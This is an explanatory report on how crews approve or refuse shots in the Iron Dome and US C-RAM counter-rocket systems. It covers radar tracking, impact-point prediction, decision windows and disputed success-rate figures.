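# Human decisions in rocket, artillery and mortar defense: Iron Dome and C-RAM

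## Rockets, mortars and the systems that shoot them down

Counter-RAM systems detect incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds (RAM) and destroy them in flight. Two of the best-known are Iron Dome, which has protected Israeli towns and cities since 2011, and the American C-RAM system, which US forces took to Iraq in 2005 to protect their bases. Iron Dome fires missiles and the American system fires a gun, but the sequence is much the same. A radar picks up the projectile, a computer works out where it will land, and if that place is worth protecting, the system prepares a shot. A crew at a console then has seconds to approve, change or refuse the shot. Whether the approval is a real decision or a formality depends on the weapons, the threats and the crew's work.

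### The projectiles

A mortar is a tube that lobs a small bomb along a steep arc. An artillery gun fires a shell faster and usually farther. A rocket carries its own motor, which burns only for the first part of the flight. All three are old, fairly cheap weapons that suit an attacker who cannot face an army in the open. In *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives*, Bloodsworth (2009), the test chief of the US Army's C-RAM program office, described what each offers an attacker. Mortar teams can set up and fire quickly, with acceptable accuracy, and are hard to find. Rocket teams can fire by remote control or on a delay, so nobody has to be near the launcher. Light artillery is more accurate but easier to locate. Large fixed bases are natural targets for all three. In *Analysis Of Weapon Systems Protecting Military Camps Against Mortar Fire*, Graswald,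 Shaydurov and Rothe (2007) chose the mortar as the most likely threat to a camp because it is available worldwide and works well for guerrillas.

Rockets and mortars vary widely in range. *The Threat of Rockets from the Gaza Strip*, by the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center, described an arsenal in Gaza that included mortars with ranges of 3 to 10 kilometers, several thousand rockets with ranges of up to 20 kilometers, and the Iranian Fajr-5 rocket, whose 75-kilometer range was enough to reach Tel Aviv.

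A projectile's flight time can be estimated from its range. If it leaves the ground at 45 degrees and meets no air resistance, it stays aloft for √(2R/g), where R is the range and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. That is about 25 seconds for a range of 3 kilometers, 45 seconds for 10 kilometers, a little over a minute for 20 and about two minutes for 75. Real flight times differ because air slows the projectile, a rocket's motor pushes it for part of the way, and a steeply fired mortar round stays up longer than a flat shot to the same spot. Still, flights last from seconds to a couple of minutes, and people on the ground get only part of that time as warning. Israeli sirens have given residents near Gaza roughly 10 to 45 seconds to find shelter, depending on their distance from the launch site.

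Defense is possible because most of these projectiles cannot steer. Once a mortar round has left its tube, or a rocket's motor has burned out, only gravity and the air act on it. A computer can therefore use radar measurements of its position and speed over a short stretch of the flight to calculate the rest of the path, forward to the predicted impact point and back to the launcher. Wind and small differences between rockets add a margin of error. The paths of guided rockets and drones are harder to predict because they can turn.

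### Iron Dome

Israel began developing Iron Dome in 2007, after a war in which Hezbollah, the armed movement based in Lebanon, fired thousands of rockets into northern Israel. According to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, by the Washington research institute CSIS (last revised July 2021), the final tests took place in 2010 and the first units deployed in 2011.

An Iron Dome unit, or battery, has a radar, a battle management system and three or four launchers. The radar detects and tracks the incoming projectile. The battle management system, made up of a computer and the crew's consoles, uses the track to predict the impact point and propose a shot. Each launcher holds up to 20 interceptor missiles, called Tamirs, so a fully loaded battery has 60 to 80 ready to fire. The crew operates the launchers over a wireless link, so they can stand well away from the crew and the radar. A Tamir is 3 meters long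 and weighs 90 kilograms at launch. It flies toward the target on guidance from the ground, closes in using its own small radar, and destroys the target with a fragmentation warhead. According to CSIS, one battery can defend up to 150 square kilometers and engage targets up to 70 kilometers away.

Commanders decide in advance which areas a battery defends, and the battery normally fires only at projectiles it predicts will land there. CSIS reports that armed groups launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar rounds at Israel in the summer of 2014. Israel identified around 800 as threats to population centers, and Iron Dome shot down 735 of those. Israel fired no interceptor at more than four in five of the projectiles, and the success rate of about 90 percent that it claimed for that summer covers only the rest.

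Newer and more impressive figures call for the same caution. Yuval Steinitz, chairman of Rafael, the state-owned company that makes Iron Dome, told a conference that Hamas and Hezbollah had fired about 40,000 rockets at Israel since October 2023. He said Iron Dome had intercepted most of them, with a success rate of 98 or even 99 percent, according to Enikos.gr's *Ισραήλ*, a Greek news item drawing on Reuters. Rafael's chief executive, Yoav Turgeman, said in an interview that Iron Dome and David's Sling, a longer-range Israeli system, had made more than 11,000 interceptions over their whole service, UA.News reported in *Rafael says Tamir stockpiles grew after wars with Iran*. That is far less than half of 40,000. The two accounts are consistent only if the success rate covers just the rockets Israel chose to engage, and if Israel fired no interceptor at most of the 40,000. Both men represent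 the manufacturer, and neither figure comes with data that an outsider could check.

### US C-RAM

The American system began in June 2004, when US commanders in Iraq made an urgent request for a way to destroy mortar rounds in flight. According to the Pentagon test office's assessment for fiscal year 2006, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, the warning equipment arrived in February 2005 and the first gun in May 2005. Bloodsworth records the first interception in combat in March 2006, which was also the first by any gun of that type.

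The Army assembled C-RAM largely from equipment that it or the other services already had. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)/Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC)*, a handbook entry from 2012, lists seven functions: sense, warn, respond, intercept, command and control, shape, and protect. Sensing, warning and intercepting matter most for the crew's decision. Several radars, including the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar and the larger Firefinder, detect incoming rounds, and command software combines the radars' tracks. Sirens, loudspeakers and lights warn people in the part of the base where the round will probably land. The land-based Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun with six barrels, is used to intercept rounds. The Army borrowed the gun from the Navy, whose ships carry it as a last defense against missiles.

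The gun fires hundreds of rounds at a single target. General Dynamics' *20mm C-RAM* (2017), a maker's data sheet for the ammunition, gives an effective range of more than 2,000 meters. A circle of that radius covers about 13 square kilometers, which is enough for a base but a small fraction of the area CSIS gives for one Iron Dome battery. The short range also means that the gun engages an incoming round only when it is already close.

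By March 2009, according to Bloodsworth, 15 bases had the sensing and warning equipment, but only 3 of them had guns to intercept incoming rounds. At the other 12, US C-RAM only warned people to take cover. The system also calculated where a round had come from, so that a commander could strike back at the people who had fired it. In September 2005, it supported an attack on two mortar teams in which 11 people were killed and 5 captured. The decision to strike back is separate from the decision to fire at a round in the air, and a different person makes it, with more time to think.

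The test office judged the sensing, warning and intercepting functions very effective in reducing casualties, but published no figures with that judgment. It also described the units' organization and tactics as ad hoc. Crews had worked out their procedures during demonstrations and in Iraq. The system's formal design is therefore a weak guide to what its operators did in the early years.

"C-RAM" stands for counter rocket, artillery and mortar, and many writers use it for every system of this kind, including Iron Dome. Others mean only the American system. Soldiers and journalists often mean just its gun, and General Dynamics has put the name on a cartridge. Clearer terms are "counter-RAM defense" for the whole class, "US C-RAM" for the American combination of radars, software, sirens and guns, and "land-based Phalanx" for the gun.

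### Wrong shots and wrong refusals

A crew can go wrong by approving a shot it should have stopped or by stopping one it should have approved.

The most serious mistake is to hit a friendly aircraft. Helicopters and planes fly in and out of bases, often at low altitude and within the gun's range. The Pentagon test office therefore described the system's purpose as attacking incoming fire "without causing collateral damage or aircraft fratricide" (fratricide is the military word for killing one's own side). Collateral damage includes harm from whatever falls back to earth. A gun that fires hundreds of rounds at a mortar bomb will miss with most of them, so the ammunition destroys itself in the air. Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, an Army newspaper report from the training ground at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, wrote that this reduces injuries on the ground. It does not eliminate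 the risk, because fragments still come down, as do the remains of a Tamir and the rocket it has hit.

Firing at nothing, or at a rocket bound for an empty field, also wastes an interceptor. CSIS cites estimates of $40,000 to $50,000 for each Tamir. The lost supply perhaps matters more than the money, since during a long attack a battery can use up the missiles on its launchers and a country can run down its stock. Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad*, on the Iranian missile strikes of March 2026, reported that stockpiles influence Israel's policy for choosing which air defense system to fire. Any defense with a limited supply of interceptors has the same problem, although the Iranian missiles were far larger than anything Iron Dome was built for and the interceptors were of other types.

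Wrongly refusing to intercept a projectile lets it land. The 2006 war in Lebanon gives some idea of the harm this can do, because Israel did not yet have Iron Dome. CSIS counts 3,970 rockets from Hezbollah, of which 901 landed in population centers, and 44 Israelis killed. That is about one death for every 20 rockets that landed in population centers, at a time when many residents had left or were living in shelters. This is a rough figure, since a single rocket may kill nobody or a whole family. Sirens also reduce casualties when a rocket is not intercepted, because the warning does not depend on interception.

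If a rocket appears to be heading for a town and the sky is clear of aircraft, firing an unnecessary Tamir costs tens of thousands of dollars, while failing to fire a necessary one may lead to deaths. A sensible crew would therefore approve the shot even with considerable doubt about where the rocket will land. The case for firing is weaker when an aircraft may be in the way, or when so many rockets are coming that each wasted interceptor leaves a later rocket unopposed.

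### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automated weapons distinguish two roles for a person. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until someone approves. A banking app works this way when it prepares a transfer and waits for the customer to press "confirm". With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself unless someone stops it. Adaptive cruise control is similar, since the car brakes and accelerates on its own while the driver watches, ready to take over.

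The same gun can serve in either arrangement. *MK 15*, a 2021 U.S. Navy fact page, states that the Phalanx on ships automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets. A sailor who supervises it in that mode and can switch it off is on the loop. For the land version, Kenney described a human operator who certifies the target before the gun fires, which puts the operator in the loop. Bloodsworth's diagram of US C-RAM shows a message labeled "Fire Permit" on the link between the command software and the gun. The label suggests that permission is a distinct step, but it does not establish that a person gives permission separately for every round.

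In practice, the difference is what happens when the operator is distracted or cannot decide. With an operator in the loop, the gun does not fire and the mortar round lands, while with an operator on the loop, the gun fires regardless of what is in front of it. But "in the loop" means only that someone must press a button before the gun fires. That person may judge each case carefully or press whenever the screen lights up.

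### When an approval is substantive

An approval is substantive when the person giving it has relevant information, time to use it, a real alternative, and the power to change the outcome. Each of these conditions can serve as a test.

1. Information: does the crew have information that the machine lacks or can get wrong? A call from the control tower about a helicopter that has just taken off would count. A second look at the computer's own conclusion would not, unless the crew had some means of finding an error in it.
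2. Time: can the crew take in that information and act on it before the last moment at which a shot can still succeed?
3. Alternative: is there something else the crew could reasonably do, such as hold fire, wait for a better track or use fewer interceptors? A person who may refuse in principle, but would face the certain loss of a barracks for doing so, has little to choose between.
4. Power: does the crew's answer settle what happens? It does not if another operator or an automatic mode will fire anyway.

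An approval has to pass all four, because even excellent information doesn't help a crew that has no time to read it.

How often crews depart from the machine's proposals is evidence for applying these tests, not a separate test. Suppose that 2 proposals in 1,000 are wrong. A perfect crew would refuse those 2 and approve 99.8 percent, while a crew that never looked at the screen would approve 100 percent. It would be hard to tell the crews apart from those rates. A high approval rate may therefore reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or it may reflect a reliable machine and a crew that knows the harm a wrong refusal can do. Frequent refusals don't prove good judgment either, since a confused crew would also refuse often. It is more informative to examine what the crew knew and did in the few cases where the machine was wrong.

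## How the systems predict where a rocket will land and choose what to shoot

Crews approve shots that software has calculated. The software of Iron Dome and US C-RAM is not public, but published research on tracking projectiles explains the steps from radar echo to proposed shot and where errors arise.

### From echo to track

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance (about 67 millionths of a second for 10 kilometers), and the direction of the beam gives its bearing and angle above the horizon. Every reading is slightly off. Crus, da Silva and Apolinário (2025), in *Enhanced Ballistic Trajectory Estimation from Radar Data Using the Cubature Kalman Filter*, simulated a modern radar with typical errors of 10 meters in distance and 2 milliradians in angle. At their assumed distance of 14 kilometers, the angular error alone shifts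 the apparent position by 28 meters.

One reading gives only a position, and a second adds a rough velocity. If each reading is off by 10 meters and they come a tenth of a second apart, the calculated speed will typically be wrong by about 140 meters per second, half the speed of a fast mortar round. Taking the readings a second apart reduces the error to 14 meters per second, but over 30 seconds of flight that still puts the predicted position off by more than 400 meters. So the computer builds a track, which is a series of readings that fit one moving object. Bar-Shalom, Willett and colleagues (2012), in *Impact Point Prediction for Thrusting Projectiles in the Presence of Wind*, used 12 readings, about a second's worth, to get a starting estimate.

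A tracker has to work even when some radar pulses return no usable echo. In *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026), a paper on radars that follow many targets at once, the tracker can start a track from a sequence such as hit, hit, miss, hit. It then calculates the target's initial velocity from the last two hits.

Most of what a radar detects is not a RAM threat. Birds are far too slow, and clouds drift with the wind. An airplane can be as fast as a mortar round, but its wings hold it up, so it does not fall like an unpowered object. The computer can test for this by predicting the next reading as if only gravity and air resistance acted on the object. If the readings keep differing from the predictions by more than the radar's normal error, the object is probably steering or under power. Bullets are harder to exclude because they are ballistic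 too.

The American command software, FAAD C2 (Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control), also checks aircraft by matching radar tracks with the positions that friendly forces and civil aircraft broadcast, according to a solicitation on the procurement site BidNet Direct. An aircraft with a broken or silent transmitter would not appear in those broadcasts.

### From track to predicted impact point

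Once the computer has a track, it needs a model of how the projectile moves. Crus and colleagues use a standard one, which treats the projectile as a single point with mass:

dv/dt = −(ρSC / 2m) |v| v + g

Here v is the velocity, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of the air, S is the projectile's cross-sectional area, m is its mass and C is its drag coefficient, which depends on its shape and its speed relative to the speed of sound. The first term is drag, which points against the motion and grows with the square of the speed. Air density falls with height h, roughly as ρ = 1.225 e^(−h/8,400) kilograms per cubic meter, with h in meters, so a projectile that climbs high meets less drag near the top of its arc.

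In one simulation, an 81 mm mortar round weighing 4.2 kilograms leaves the tube at 302 meters per second. With an assumed drag coefficient of 0.2, drag initially slows the round by about 14 meters per second every second, a stronger effect than gravity's. The computer does not know the mass or shape of an enemy's round, but it needs only the combination SC/m, which is the round's cross-sectional area times its drag coefficient, divided by its mass. It can estimate this value from the round's track, because a round with more drag for its mass loses speed faster.

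*Practical Assessment of Real-Time Impact Point Estimators for Smart Weapons*, by Fresconi, Cooper and Costello, found that for a 155 mm artillery shell fired almost 15 kilometers, a model without drag overshot the true impact point by more than 200 meters for much of the flight. A spinning shell also drifts sideways, which the simple equation above leaves out. In the paper's steeper test shot of about 17 kilometers, the drift exceeded 400 meters. Mortar bombs usually have fins and do not drift this way, so it helps to know which type of projectile is coming. Ravindra, Bar-Shalom and Willett (2010) developed a method that uses radar readings from the first half of the flight to identify whether fins or spin stabilize the projectile.

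While a rocket's motor burns, thrust pushes it forward and drag pulls it back along the same line, so the radar can measure only their combined effect. Bar-Shalom and colleagues dealt with this by running four sets of estimates side by side, each with a different starting guess for drag, and keeping the set that best matched the radar readings. Even so, they warn that a meaningful prediction is impossible without knowing when the motor stops. In practice, the system has to track the rocket for a while after burnout. The wait for burnout can be short. The 70 mm rocket that Crus and colleagues simulated burned for 1.2 seconds of a 40-second flight.

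### How the estimate improves

The usual tool for combining noisy readings is the Kalman filter, a running estimate that each new radar reading corrects. The filter first uses the equation of motion to predict where the projectile should be by now. When the reading arrives, it moves the estimate part of the way from the prediction toward the reading:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

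The weight K depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the radar reading. When the prediction is much less certain, K is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading. K is close to 0 when the prediction is already good, so one odd reading changes the estimate very little.

If the prediction and the reading each have a typical error of 10 meters, K is one half and the new estimate has a typical error of about 7 meters. Another reading with the same error brings it down to a little under 6. *Adaptive Resource Management in Cognitive Radar via Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2025) gives equations in which each prediction step adds some uncertainty to allow for anything the model leaves out, such as a gust of wind, so the error levels off instead of shrinking to zero. A counter-RAM tracker runs the same procedure on position, velocity and drag together,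 so a better position estimate also improves the estimates of velocity and drag.

The computer then projects the estimate and its uncertainty forward in small time steps until the height reaches zero. This gives a predicted impact point with an ellipse around it, usually longer in the direction of flight because small errors in speed and drag make the round fall long or short. Bar-Shalom and colleagues size the ellipse to contain the true impact point 99 percent of the time and suggest using it as a warning zone. Its edge lies about three standard deviations (a measure of typical error) from the center.

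Their simulations show roughly how large the errors are. They modeled three sizes of mortar round, with ranges of about 3.6, 5.7 and 7.2 kilometers, and a radar with errors of 10 meters in distance and 5 milliradians in angle. The table gives the root-mean-square error in still air. This kind of average gives extra weight to large errors.

| Share of flight observed | 60 mm round (30 s flight) | 81 mm round (37 s flight) | 120 mm round (41 s flight) |
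|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 521 m | 464 m | 748 m |
| 20% | 162 m | 427 m | 523 m |
| 30% | 104 m | 202 m | 309 m |
| 40% | 61 m | 107 m | 131 m |
| 50% | 43 m | 48 m | 49 m |

For the 81 mm round, the error in the predicted landing point falls from nearly half a kilometer after about 6 seconds to about 50 meters after 18. A more accurate radar also reduces the error, but not as much as more time does. With radar errors of 5 meters and 3 milliradians, the prediction for the same round is still off by 137 meters after 30 percent of the flight. Wind has a smaller effect. A crosswind and a tailwind of 7 meters per second each raise the error at the halfway point from 48 to 63 meters if the computer doesn't account for them, and hardly at all if it has the right wind data.

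Bar-Shalom and colleagues treat 10 percent of the range as the largest acceptable error, which is 570 meters for the 81 mm round. That may be accurate enough to decide which part of a large base should hear a siren, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a round will land just inside or just outside a town.

These simulations assume flat ground and no missed or false echoes, so errors are probably larger in practice. Better filters can reduce them considerably. Crus and colleagues tested three versions of the Kalman filter on an 81 mm round that the radar observed near the top of its arc. With the best version, half of the predictions fell within 63 meters of the true impact point, compared with 227 meters for the oldest. But they gave the filters the round's drag characteristics in advance, which a real defense would have to estimate or look up. Collecting the radar readings takes longer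 than computing the prediction, which took each filter a quarter of a second or less.

### A round at the edge of a town

The computer then compares the predicted impact ellipse with the defended area, which people drew before the attack. This is easy when the whole ellipse lies in the middle of a town or in an empty field, but difficult when it crosses the boundary of the defended area.

In a hypothetical case, an 81 mm round is flying toward the straight edge of a town. After 11 seconds, the predicted impact point is 150 meters short of the edge, and the standard deviation along the line of flight is 200 meters, close to the figure in the table. If the errors follow a bell curve, the round has about a 23 percent chance of reaching the town, because it would have to land more than 0.75 standard deviations beyond the predicted point. The 99 percent ellipse extends about 600 meters beyond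 that point, so about 450 meters of it lie inside the town.

The same radar data can lead the system to propose a shot or not, depending on the threshold for engagement. Suppose a round has a 20 percent chance of landing in the town. The system proposes a shot if the rule is to engage anything with at least a 10 percent chance, but not if the threshold is 30 percent.

After the radar tracks the round for 7 more seconds, the standard deviation drops to 50 meters. If the predicted point is now 100 meters short of the town's edge, the round would have to overshoot by two standard deviations to reach the town, which has about a 2 percent chance of happening. Under the 10 percent rule, the system no longer proposes a shot. A more cautious rule, to engage whenever any part of the ellipse touches the town, would still call for one, because the ellipse extends about 50 meters into the town.

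Waiting those 7 seconds would have saved an interceptor here, but it would also have left less time to decide, and the round might equally have been heading for the town. A crew can probably add little to this part of the decision. They cannot independently measure the round's speed or work out a better ellipse in their heads. They could notice that a case is marginal, but only if the display shows the uncertainty. The trade publication Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* lists what Iron Dome operators see on their digital map: the launch point, current location and projected impact point of each threat, the recommended interception, the firing units, the protected areas and the protected airspace. The list does not include an ellipse or a probability. If operators really see only a point and a red mark, they can hardly tell a 23 percent threat from a 99 percent one.

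### Choosing a Tamir and a launcher

Once Iron Dome has classed a rocket as a threat, its battle management system has to plan an interception. The computer can pick a point on the rocket's predicted path, work out how long a Tamir interceptor from a given launcher would take to get there, and subtract that from the rocket's predicted arrival time to find when the Tamir must launch. If that time has already passed, that launcher can no longer intercept the rocket at that point. The decision window closes at the latest workable launch time across all points and launchers.

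According to Defense Update's account of a demonstration, the system performs over 800 such calculations for each target within a few seconds. It looks for the best match of target, interceptor, launcher and launch unit, and tries to destroy the target outside the protected areas. The plan must also avoid no-fire zones, limit collateral damage and keep clear of friendly aircraft. The system then presents its recommended plan for the operator's approval, along with alternatives the operator can choose.

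Defense Update describes a demonstration but gives no test data, and it doesn't say how many targets were in the air or how often the preferred plan was a good one. The figure of 800 solutions is plausible, though. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) breaks each incoming path into 30 possible interception points. With four launchers, that makes 120 combinations for each path, and trying several launch times for each combination would soon take the total past 800. A computer that produces this many solutions has searched widely, but the aircraft positions or no-fire zones it used could still be wrong, and such an error would affect all 800.

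When several rockets arrive together, the system has to divide its interceptors among them. Hong (2026) proved in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that if the threats are identical, the interceptors are identical and all of them launch at once, the best plan is to spread them as evenly as possible. Suppose four interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of a hit, face two rockets. With two interceptors assigned to each, a rocket has a 4 percent chance of getting through, so an average of 0.08 rockets are missed. If each interceptor picks a rocket at random, the average rises to 0.26, because sometimes three or four go after the same one. Real rockets are not identical, since one may be heading for a hospital and another for a car park, and a battery with enough time can fire once, see the result and fire again. Still, a crew that overrides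 the plan for one rocket may be taking an interceptor from another, and would need to see the whole allocation to know.

### One set of tracks for the sirens and the gun

US C-RAM must make the same prediction with a different arrangement of equipment. Several radars feed FAAD C2. Besides the Firefinder and the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar, Bloodsworth's diagram includes the Swedish-designed Giraffe and the Sentinel air defense radar, along with acoustic sensors that detect the sound of a launch. The radars send a state vector, which is the round's position and velocity at a given moment. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Sentinel A4 Surveillance Radar*, describes a newer Sentinel that will detect aircraft as well as RAM threats and supply the threats' launch and impact points.

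Combining radars can locate a round more precisely than using one alone. A radar with errors of 10 meters in distance and 5 milliradians in angle locates a round 5 kilometers away to within about 10 meters along its line of sight, but only about 25 meters across it. A second radar placed to the side is precise in the direction where the first is weak. But the software must first determine that both are tracking the same round. If it fails, it may count one round as two, or two as one.

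According to the solicitation on BidNet Direct, FAAD C2 sets off local warnings if the predicted impact point is in the defended area. It also determines whether the land-based Phalanx gun can engage the round and whether the line of fire would endanger friendly aircraft, and it directs the gun to track the round. An officer called the Battle Captain makes the final decision to let the gun fire.

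The sirens and the gun thus depend on the same prediction, but a mistake with the gun can do more harm. A siren that sounds for a round landing 300 meters away only sends people to shelter unnecessarily. The software can sound it early, while the ellipse is still large, and without information about aircraft. A gun that fires too readily can hit a helicopter. This is presumably why, in the description, the software starts the warnings itself but an officer decides whether to fire.

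### How the gun corrects its aim

FAAD C2 directs the gun to the right part of the sky, and the gun's own radar then takes over. This radar has to be much more precise than the ones that made the original prediction, because the target may be only 8 centimeters wide and, at 1,500 meters, an aiming error of 1 milliradian puts the bullets 1.5 meters to one side.

The gun must also fire well ahead of the target. If its bullets average 1,000 meters per second, they take 1.5 seconds to travel 1,500 meters. In the simulations, the 81 mm mortar round hit the ground at 200 meters per second, and at that speed it would travel 300 meters before the bullets arrived. A small error in estimating the round's speed or the wind's effect on the bullets is enough to make the gun miss.

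The Phalanx corrects its aim as it fires, a method called closed-loop spotting. Its radar tracks the target and the gun's own bullets at the same time. The computer measures the angle by which the bullets are missing and shifts the aim to close the gap, repeating this for as long as the gun fires. A briefing by Raytheon, the gun's manufacturer, lists the steps for the naval version as detection, threat assessment, tracking, opening fire, measuring the angular miss and continuous correction. It also lists programmable "no-engage sectors", directions in which the gun will not engage targets.

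The gun fires its first bullets before the radar can correct the aim. The land-based version fires 3,000 or 4,500 shots per minute, according to a Raytheon data sheet. At the higher rate, the gun has fired about 110 bullets by the time the first has traveled 1,500 meters and the radar can measure how far it missed a target at that distance. This is one reason the gun uses so much ammunition on a single incoming round. The magazine holds 1,550 bullets, enough for 21 seconds at the full rate, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*.

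These corrections come many times a second and depend on measurements nobody can see, so no person could make them. The Battle Captain can decide whether the gun starts firing and perhaps when it stops, but the aiming in between is entirely automatic.

### What a 90 percent success rate counts

Iron Dome's published success rates cover only the rockets it engaged, so they depend on how the system selects its targets. Figures in The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* illustrate this for one round of fighting with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group in Gaza. Of every 100 rockets the group launched, about 17 misfired or came down in Gaza. Of the 83 that reached Israel, 40 percent, or 33, threatened populated areas. At the claimed interception rate of 97 percent, Iron Dome destroyed 32 of those, about a third of all the rockets launched.

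The 2014 war produced the most detailed figures and the most heated debate. Aviation Week's *A Matter Of Perspective* reported that Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile defense expert, used published information to estimate that almost 2,200 rockets flew into areas Iron Dome protected and that the system engaged roughly half of them. Of the rockets it engaged, 1 of 66 got through to Tel Aviv, 15 of 170 to Ashdod and 84 of 735 to the regions closest to Gaza. In total, 100 of 971 got through, which gives the 89.7 percent success rate Rubin announced. The failure rate rises from under 2 percent in Tel Aviv to over 11 percent near Gaza, where the system has the least time to respond.

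The exact counts are less certain than the percentage. The CSIS count for that summer gives 735 as the total number of interceptions, so one of the two accounts may have attached the number to the wrong quantity. Both still give a figure of about 90 percent.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, rejected such figures. After the fighting of November 2012, he and two colleagues put the success rate at about 5 percent, while Israel claimed 87 percent, according to Shapir's *How Many Rockets Did Iron Dome Shoot Down?* (2013). In 2014 he put it below 5 percent. *MIT Expert Says Israel's Much-Vaunted Iron Dome Only 5% Effective*, in The Forward, reported that he relied on photographs, videos and Israeli insurance claims, and attributed the low casualties to shelters, early warning and the small size of Hamas's rockets.

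The video evidence is the weakest part of Postol's case. Rubin replied that people had filmed most of the images from close to the launchers, which foreshortens the flight so much that viewers can only guess an interceptor's direction. The Jerusalem Post's *Is the Iron Dome effective*, an opinion article, added that the incoming rocket does not appear in the footage, so a viewer cannot tell whether the interceptor hit it. Even the critics disagreed about what they saw. Richard Lloyd, who shared many of Postol's doubts, estimated a success rate of 30 to 40 percent from the same footage, according to an opinion piece in the Jewish Journal. The defenders' case also requires a good deal of trust, because the Jerusalem Post article says the military's sensor data settle the matter but that the military never releases them.

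Casualty and damage figures can help estimate Iron Dome's performance despite the secrecy. Rubin calculated one civilian death for every 79 rockets in 2006, one for every 220 in 2012 and one for every 1,950 in 2014. He asked whether people had simply learned to run to the shelters faster, but better warnings and smaller rockets could also explain part of the decline. Property damage is a better test because it doesn't depend on whether people take shelter. An independent researcher's article in The Conversation, *As missiles fly, a look at Israel's Iron Dome interceptor*, compared damage claims per rocket over four conflicts, adjusting for differences between the rockets. It found 4.4 and 3.9 for the first two conflicts, 4.3 for 2012 and 1.5 for 2014. On this evidence, Postol had a point about 2012, when Iron Dome seems to have made little difference, but was wrong about 2014.

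The same researcher estimated that Iron Dome intercepted 59 to 75 percent of all threatening rockets in 2014. He counted a rocket as threatening if it struck a populated area anywhere in Israel or Iron Dome intercepted it. His estimate is compatible with an official rate of about 90 percent, which covers only areas that had a battery. For example, if 75 of 100 threatening rockets head for defended towns and Iron Dome stops 92 percent of those, it stops 69 of the 100.

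The wider count also includes a mistake that the official rate can leave out. If the computer wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in a field, and it lands in a town, Iron Dome never engages it. The rocket therefore does not count as a failed interception or lower the success rate. The same could happen when the crew wrongly decides not to fire. The official rate measures how well the Tamirs hit their assigned targets, not how well the system and the crew chose what to engage.

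## How many seconds remain for a person, and what a salvo does to them

The decision window runs from the first usable track to the last moment a shot can still succeed. The exact lengths of this window for Iron Dome and US C-RAM are not public, but a short calculation gives a reasonable estimate.

### From flight time to decision window

The formula for flight time without air resistance extends from 45 degrees to any launch angle θ:

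T = √(2R tan θ / g)

At a range of 5 kilometers, the calculated flight time is about 32 seconds for a 45-degree launch and 19 seconds for a 20-degree launch. A projectile launched at 276 meters per second can reach that range at either 20 or 70 degrees, but the steeper flight lasts 53 seconds. A crew therefore has much less time to respond to a flat-flying rocket than to a typical mortar round.

Air resistance changes these times, but the formula still gives a reasonable estimate. For a 45-degree shot with a range of 5.7 kilometers, it gives 34 seconds. Bar-Shalom and colleagues included drag and got 37 seconds for a mortar round with that range.

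The crew gets only part of the flight:

decision window = planned interception time − interceptor's flight time − tracking time

The planned interception time is measured from the enemy's launch. Suppose the radar needs 4 seconds to produce a usable track and the interceptor needs 6 seconds to reach the target. In the 45-degree case, interception at 24 seconds leaves a window of 14 seconds. In the 20-degree case, interception at 14 seconds leaves 4 seconds. These inputs are assumptions, not measurements of Iron Dome, and the table shows how changing them affects the window.

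| Assumptions | 45° launch | 20° launch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s to track, 6 s of interceptor flight | 14 s | 4 s |
| Slower track: 8 s | 10 s | 0 s |
| More distant launcher: 10 s of interceptor flight | 10 s | 0 s |
| Faster system: 2 s to track, 4 s of interceptor flight | 18 s | 8 s |
| First case, but interception 3 s later | 17 s | 7 s |

A delay of 4 seconds is a nuisance in the first column, but in the second it leaves no time for a human decision. Intercepting later allows more time to decide, but the debris falls closer to the town. In the 45-degree case, a delay of 3 seconds lowers the interception from about 930 meters above the ground to about 650.

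A shorter range also leaves less time. With the first set of assumptions and an interception 5 seconds before impact, a 20-degree shot from 3 kilometers leaves the crew no time to decide. According to CEPA, a Washington research institute, one weakness that armed groups in Gaza exploited in May 2021 was that some rockets' flights are too short for interception. Greenberg (2026), in *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses*, gives 4 kilometers as the shortest range at which Iron Dome protects. A rocket fired from 20 kilometers at 45 degrees flies for 64 seconds. Even with 8 seconds of tracking, 10 seconds of interceptor flight and an interception 10 seconds before impact, the crew has 36 seconds to decide. An officer quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control* said the shortest decisions take three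 to five seconds, close to the time calculated for the flat shot from 5 kilometers.

The prediction also improves during the window. In the 14-second example, the window opens after an eighth of the flight and closes after a little more than half. In the mortar simulations by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, the predicted impact point was typically off by about 500 meters or more near the first of those points in the flight and by about 50 meters near the second. A crew that waits 12 seconds before approving therefore has a much better prediction than one that approves at once, but only 2 seconds left to act on it.

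### The same sum for a gun

The land-based Phalanx has to wait until a round is within about 2 kilometers. Suppose the gun stands next to the predicted impact point and the same two projectiles approach from 5 kilometers away. The 45-degree shot comes within 2 kilometers after about 21 seconds, and the 20-degree shot after about 12. If the radar needs 4 seconds to establish a track and the bullets take 2 seconds to cover those 2 kilometers, the officer has about 15 seconds before the gun should open fire on the 45-degree shot, and about 6 for the 20-degree shot.

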